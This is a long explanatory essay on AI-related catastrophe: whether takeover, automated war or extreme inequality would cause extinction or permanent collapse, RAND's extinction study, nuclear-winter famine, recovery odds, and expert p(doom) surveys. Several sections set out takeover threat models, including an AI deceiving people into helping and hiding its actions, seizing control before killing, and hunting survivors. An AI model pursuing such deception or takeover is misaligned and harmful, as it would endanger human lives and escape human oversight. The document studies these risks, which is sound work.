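Rendall and colleagues also want countries to share alignment methods with their rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But the same methods could, by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reasoning, help an authoritarian government build AI that its leader could rely on.

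## Whether a catastrophe would end in extinction or permanent collapse

Any of the three pathways could kill a great many people or leave them powerless without causing extinction or permanent collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that for humanity to die out, a disaster has to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who thought the difficulty of doing this was perhaps the most common argument in the tournament against extinction by AI.

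### The RAND study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer's team at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the collapse of society didn't count as extinction. The team considered three ways an AI might try to kill everyone.

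The first was nuclear war, and the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with it. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team concluded, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs.

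The RAND team worried more about an engineered pandemic. They thought one could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill those people some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying they couldn't tell whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

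The last case was deliberate climate change. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and releasing enough of them could make the whole planet too hot for people. The team called this scenario "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They were unsure what AI would add, however, because the danger comes from the gases, and an AI would have to hide an enormous manufacturing effort from international monitors.

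In all three cases, Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

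The last condition is the hardest to meet today, because AI still depends on people to run its power stations and data centres. A separate RAND paper suggests how this could change, warning that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

The study tested whether extinction by AI is possible, so it gives little idea of how likely that is. "Conclusively" is also a demanding standard. Vermeer himself writes that it's "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. He supports research on AI safety but not a halt to AI development, because people greatly value the benefits they expect from it.

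### The survivor arithmetic

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive, in line with Vermeer's figure. Each further 9 in the death rate, starting with 99.999 per cent, would leave a tenth as many.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

Vermeer thinks roughly 4,000 people could still revive the human species. A disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million to leave that few.

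The number of survivors depends even more on how many people a disease infects than on how deadly it is. Suppose a disease kills 99.99 per cent of the people who catch it, but 1 per cent of humanity never catches it. About 820,000 infected people would survive, along with 83 million who were never infected. Making the disease deadlier would hardly reduce the total number of survivors.

Recovery could also be less likely than the total number of survivors suggests, because they might be widely scattered. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, and a village of 500 would have about a 5 per cent chance of having any survivors. Many survivors might never find each other. A few thousand people on a remote island, with their families, boats and gardens intact, might have better prospects than 100,000 scattered individuals.

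### Objections to the RAND study

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. The team was in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

The objection may be true, but it's hard to act on. One commenter on the reply asked for an example of a strategy the team had missed, and pointed out that even a rogue AI would have limited tools.

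The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. That is about one death per 8,000 inhabitants, not counting soldiers killed in the previous days of fighting. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed. It could also force some people to build weapons for use against the rest, and past genocides have needed only simple technology.

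The German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, so its control could last much longer, but it would first have to win everywhere. The objection therefore implies that most of the difficulty lies in taking control of everyone rather than in killing everyone. It also doesn't explain why an AI that had already won would want people dead.

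Vermeer's team mostly assessed the three threats one at a time but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them. They also wrote that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. Three disasters that each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive would leave only 8,300, and a fourth would leave 83. But this assumes that each disaster strikes the survivors at random. A community remote enough to escape the first is more likely to escape the second, so the later disasters would probably kill a smaller share unless someone directed them at the survivors.

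### Extinction as a by-product

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in their three cases unless someone intended it. Many writers on AI takeover expect extinction without such intent, much as builders destroy an anthill that is in the way of a road. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that people are made of resources an AI could use, "such as conveniently located atoms", and depend on many more such resources.

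Machines could take the farmland, as in the inequality scenario, or fill the air with pollution that harms only living things. Critch and Tsimerman's story includes both, and most of the remaining humans in it die within a few years of the world giving up farming.

They could also overheat the planet by using energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre and, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. Using 100 times as much energy as today would therefore cause about the same warming. Using 1,000 times as much would warm the Earth by 25 to 40°C, on a simple proportional estimate, and hardly anyone could live outdoors. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in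 ten years. These figures apply to energy from sources such as nuclear fusion. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

An AI could keep people alive by growing more slowly or by moving its industry into space. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. If the AI expected to use the resources of many other star systems, it would lose less than a billionth of what it could eventually have, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to make it accept the delay. An AI might pick up such a preference in training, or it might keep humans alive because some other powerful being would reward it.

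In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky rejects the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the planet receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't give up Earth's sunlight just because the share is small, as Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks.

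Arnault's example shows that people won't pay even a low price for something they don't want, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence would have no wish to spare humans. People have wiped out hundreds of species since 1500, mostly through indifference, yet they spend a little money to protect mountain gorillas because some people care about them. Nobody knows which is the better guide to how an AI would treat humans.

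Redwood Research puts the chance of some slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at about 20 per cent. A slight motive would then exist and suffice about 70 per cent of the time. It could fail for several reasons:

- The AI might be impatient. The Earth is a tiny part of what it could have in a million years, but nearly all of what it has in the first year.
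- Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, and any that slowed down to spare people would fall behind.
- The AI might never get round to it, as people often don't with things they care about only slightly.

The notes put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 per cent if misaligned AI takes over, after allowing for other considerations, including the chance of a stronger motive. Deaths during the takeover itself and AIs that actively want to kill people bring the total to about 25 per cent, and on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. By their own description, the notes are low-effort and very speculative. One commenter, who agreed with much of the reasoning, put the chance of the AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Such a low chance would make extinction much more likely. In a reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would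 the AI kill us?*, a critic put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent.

All of these estimates concern whether people survive, not whether they recover. The AI might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. Humanity would then avoid extinction but have no more say in its future than animals in a zoo.

### Famine after nuclear war

There is more evidence about the aftermath of war than about that of any other scenario, although much of it is disputed. Most of the deaths in a nuclear war, however it started, might come from hunger. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world and block sunlight for years, cooling the surface and ruining harvests in countries that had no part in the war.

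In the main study of the resulting famine, *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues modelled crops and fisheries after six hypothetical wars that produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites their estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports that, across the scenarios, 260 million to 5.3 billion people would not have enough food two years after the war. It adds that damage to the ozone layer could in some cases cause more than 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer, far fewer than the famine would cause.

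Scientists disagree about how much soot would get that high. University scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to predict less. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of this disagreement to the laboratories' interests, since the prospect of a nuclear winter makes a first strike harder to justify. The laboratories could have this interest and still be right. The amount of cooling depends on what would burn and how high the smoke would rise, because smoke in the lower atmosphere comes down fairly quickly.

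A committee of the US National Academies did no modelling for *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and mostly avoided taking sides. It noted that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on harvests. The largest war it considered plausible involves 2,000 warheads, a sixth of the number in Vermeer's extreme case. A UN panel is due to report on the same subject in 2027.

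The high famine figures also depend on assumptions about how people would respond. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* notes that Xia and colleagues assumed countries would stop trading food completely and adapt very little. Other researchers assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation, and found that people could prevent many, perhaps all, of the deaths. Neither assumption looks very realistic. Countries would have strong reasons to keep trading, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from the explosions, when governments would most need them.

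A country's ability to feed itself would also depend on local conditions. New Zealand is far from any likely target and exports a lot of food, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that its current production of frost-resistant crops couldn't feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. The country could grow more of these crops, use greenhouses or rely on livestock that eat hardy grasses. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) found that the United States could feed its people without farming by making food in factories. That would require intact industry and supply chains, which a country at the centre of a nuclear war would not have.

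CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) summarises an October 2026 lecture by Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s. It says that estimates of the deaths range from none to everyone on Earth, and that the loss of farming could kill almost everyone. But even in Xia and colleagues' worst estimate, roughly a billion people survive, about the world's population in 1800.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

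A billion survivors would have no trouble continuing the species. A disaster that left only 800,000 would be a harder case. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 930 years, or about 9,200 years at 0.1 per cent. Both periods are short compared with the 300,000 years our species has existed.

The survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked. People in several parts of the world independently invented farming using wild plants, whereas survivors would start with crops bred over thousands of years. The seed vault on Spitsbergen in Norway holds more than a million samples in frozen ground. Ruined cities would contain more refined iron, copper and aluminium than a small population could use. Above all, the survivors would know that electricity, vaccines and engines were possible, and some books would explain how to make them.

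The remaining fuels are a weaker point in the case for recovery. The first successful American oil well, in 1859, was only 21 metres deep, and people have since used up most of the oil that was so easy to reach. Coal is more plentiful. Present methods could extract about a trillion tonnes, enough to last more than 60,000 years at the rate Britain mined it in 1800. Much of it lies too deep for people with hand tools, but some is near the surface. Wood, rivers and wind could also supply power, although making steel without coal would be slower and use up a lot of forest.

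Much of a civilisation's knowledge isn't written down. A textbook can describe how to make a drill or an antibiotic, but making one also takes experience, suppliers and thousands of other specialists. A few hundred survivors who spend all day growing food can't spare many people to learn metalwork. Paper rots and hard drives fail, so recorded knowledge is less likely to survive with each generation that can't use it. Without ships, survivors would also struggle to get seeds from a vault in the Arctic.

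Volcanic eruptions might also interrupt recovery. According to the New Zealand study, eruptions at least as large as Tambora's in 1815 occur at a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 years, so survivors who needed 930 years to recover should expect one or two. Tambora caused famines in Europe, India and China, and a similar eruption could be worse for scattered communities with small food stores.

It would probably not be fatal, however. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year, or about 0.1 per cent over 930 years. He also cites the warning that this estimate ignores how natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern society. People who had lost their traditional skills might do worse than Stone Age hunters did.

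Recovery seems more likely than not if the disaster ends and leaves hundreds of thousands of people where they can farm. This is a judgement about something that has never happened, and it could be wrong if the survivors were few and scattered or the land stayed poisoned. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preparations for recovery start before a disaster, often in the same institutions that try to prevent one. The same failure could therefore damage both prevention and recovery.

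### When the cause is still there

Soot eventually falls out of the sky, and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. After that, the survivors can fail many times and still recover, because only one group has to succeed. If 100 groups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of rebuilding, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

Recovery would be much less likely if a hostile AI remained after the catastrophe. Suppose each group needed 300 years to rebuild, and the AI had a 20 per cent chance of finding and destroying it in any decade. A group would then have about a 1 in 800 chance of surviving that long. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups rebuilt would fall from 99.4 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the survivors' chances, because signs of recovery, such as fields, smoke and radio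 signals, would make a group easier to find.

If an AI's machines occupied the best land and controlled the mines and power stations, survivors could live on the remaining land for thousands of years without ever rebuilding a civilisation, even if the AI never looked for them.

Past epidemics offer a rough parallel. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the survivors kept their land and institutions, and Europe recovered. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The Aztec and Inca states never came back, because the Spanish had taken their place. The comparison isn't clean, since the death rate was also much higher in the Americas, but the presence of a conqueror surely mattered.

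A human regime could block recovery in the same way, by keeping weapons and knowledge from everyone else. How long it lasted would depend on its yearly risk of falling. A regime with a 1 per cent risk each year has almost no chance of surviving for 1,000 years. If surveillance and obedient machines cut the risk to 1 in 100,000, it has a 99 per cent chance, but it would probably still fall within a million years. To be permanent, a regime would have to keep reducing that risk.

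### How final each scenario would be

| Scenario | What remains afterwards | Extinction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI that controls industry and weapons | Possible, on purpose or as a by-product | Very unlikely while the AI stays in control |
| Automated war | Ruined cities, a colder climate for some years, and survivors | Very hard to cause with known weapons | Likely, if the fighting stops |
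| Extreme inequality | Owners and the machines that protect them | Unlikely, since the owners are human too | Possible only if the owners lose power or choose to share it |

A takeover is the most final of the three because the AI that caused the catastrophe would still be there to prevent recovery. It would be much less final if the AI acted while it still needed human workers. The machines would then break down along with the society that maintained them, and the disaster, though terrible, would end.

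A nuclear war could kill more people in two years than a takeover or a lasting oligarchy ever would, and still be the easiest of the three to recover from. A lasting oligarchy might leave nearly everyone permanently powerless without killing anybody.

A war could also have an outcome as permanent as a takeover if it left the wrong survivors in charge. After a famine that killed billions, a government or company with working robots, power stations and food factories would have few rivals, and hungry people would have strong reasons to accept its terms.

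## What the probability estimates measure

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which AI researchers call "p(doom)", range from below 0.01 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

An estimate also depends on the period it covers. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year (an invented figure), it would be about 10 per cent over ten years, 63 per cent over a century and 99 per cent over 460 years. Two people who agree on the annual risk could therefore publish very different estimates if they choose different periods.

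### Surveys and tournaments

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, asked about extinction as well as when advanced AI would arrive. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, for forecasting threats to humanity. The institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, whose answers from May and June 2026 appear in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

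| Who answered, and when | What AI would have to cause | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | A population below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | A population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | The deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
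| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026 | The deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | About 3% |

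All the answers are medians except the Metaculus figure, which comes from an average that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports.

In the 2022 tournament, the same groups estimated the probability of both mass death and near-extinction from AI, and their answers show how much the choice of endpoint matters. The AI experts' median estimate was four times as high for mass death as for near-extinction, and the superforecasters' was almost six times as high. Dividing one median by another is crude, but both groups seem to have thought that most AI disasters causing mass death would stop short of near-extinction.

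The panel's figure isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe, although it could easily be mistaken for one. It covers events that kill 10 per cent of humanity, which would leave about 7.5 billion people alive, roughly the world's population in 2016, but excludes a bloodless takeover that leaves everyone permanently powerless.

Definitions also change when one work quotes another. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of any existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, including those that people survive.

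The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to almost the same question that Grace and colleagues asked. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years later and asked about "unimpeded" AI.

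### How wording changes the answer

To test the effect of wording, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second replaced AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first.

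| Version | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The median answer to the second question was still twice as high, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

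A separate experiment found a far larger effect. Researchers told college graduates the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this effect undermines her survey. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Also, if comparing AI with other rare dangers usually lowered estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower figures than the rest, but their figures were similar or slightly higher.

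The response rate was only 15 per cent, so worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. She is less sure what the respondents had in mind, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment. Some written comments suggest that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as still to come.

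### Individual figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction by AI at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his figure as below 0.01 per cent. Hinton and LeCun both call any such number a wild guess.

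*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break arguments made by Yampolskiy, LeCun and other guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a countermeasure to every new danger, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

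Yampolskiy's extreme figure is easier to understand given that he is asking whether control could last indefinitely. Someone could accept much of his argument and still think the next ten years will probably go well.

Estimates may also depend on how familiar experts are with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But knowing the arguments better doesn't make someone right, since people who already find them convincing are more likely to study them.

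### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and that senior staff were generally the most concerned.

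Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a conditional prediction by Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week. He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

Only Hubinger gave a probability among the four. His ten-year estimate is more than 25 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for the period up to 2100. Some of the gap may be due to four years of rapid progress in AI, and some to Hubinger working among people who think about this danger every day.

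Critics suspected a marketing stunt because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Coxon answered in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. That answer doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. But a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to tell them that it doesn't know how to control its future product.

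Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The engineer's forecast shows that people with inside knowledge can still predict badly.

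Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security might be an easier place to start than alignment. He declined to predict the future, so he didn't contradict Hubinger's figure. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less confident that a large group of cooperating agents could be contained.

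### Which scenario people had in mind

Most estimates give a single probability covering all routes to catastrophe, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports separate estimates for several scenarios. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely each scenario was to be the cause, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred.

Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI: one system that quickly takes over, many systems that seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured targets until people permanently lose some of their influence. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50 per cent. War and deliberate misuse each had a median between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20 per cent. The scenario about easily measured targets resembles gradual disempowerment. Extreme inequality wasn't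 on the list.

The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Combining the war figure with the 5 per cent median from Grace and colleagues' survey gives a risk of a little over half of 1 per cent from an AI-related war. But the two surveys took place three years apart, with different respondents and different definitions of catastrophe, so the result is only a rough guide to what such respondents might say.

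Separate figures for the military and inequality scenarios are rare, and those that exist mostly concern much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 AI experts gave each of three risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if people took practical steps to prevent it. The risks were weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. But losses of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, were enough to count as a catastrophe.

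The 2026 expert panel gave a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast is relevant to the concentration of power, but it includes changes that might not be permanent. Grace and colleagues found that 71 per cent of respondents thought AI-driven inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their question didn't separate how likely respondents thought it was from how bad they thought it would be.

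### What forecasting records can show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by then. The participants underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

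The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to give their low risk estimates less weight, because the 2026 panel considered a catastrophe five times as likely if progress was rapid. But the participants who were most accurate on the tournament's short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the least accurate ones, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose extinction estimates to trust.

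Waiting will only slowly reveal which estimates are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.01 per cent, and an observer initially considers them equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the observer should favour the second forecaster by only about 52 to 48, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

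The tournament could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. On long-term questions, it instead rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful answers but can't expose a mistake that the whole group shares.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so they regard the estimates as speculation that looks like measurement. Governments also have to set priorities, and they don't spend much on a threat such as alien invasion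 merely because nobody can rule it out.

Grace replies that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about how much good and harm it will do. She says the considered guesses of many informed people may be better than one official's unstated guess, and that the surveys disproved a common belief that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction. But she doesn't consider the forecasts reliable, and would often rather people studied the dangers further than acted on the exact numbers.

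Both sides therefore agree that the figures are imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a policy that would make sense if the risk were 5 per cent but not if it were 3. It is weaker against using the estimates to decide whether the danger deserves serious investigation, because that decision doesn't require much precision.

*The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. Once people have set a maximum, they need to know only whether the risk exceeds it. If the limit were 1 per cent by 2100, for example, the tournament's AI experts and Hubinger would both oppose going ahead, despite their very different estimates, while the superforecasters' estimate would be within the limit.
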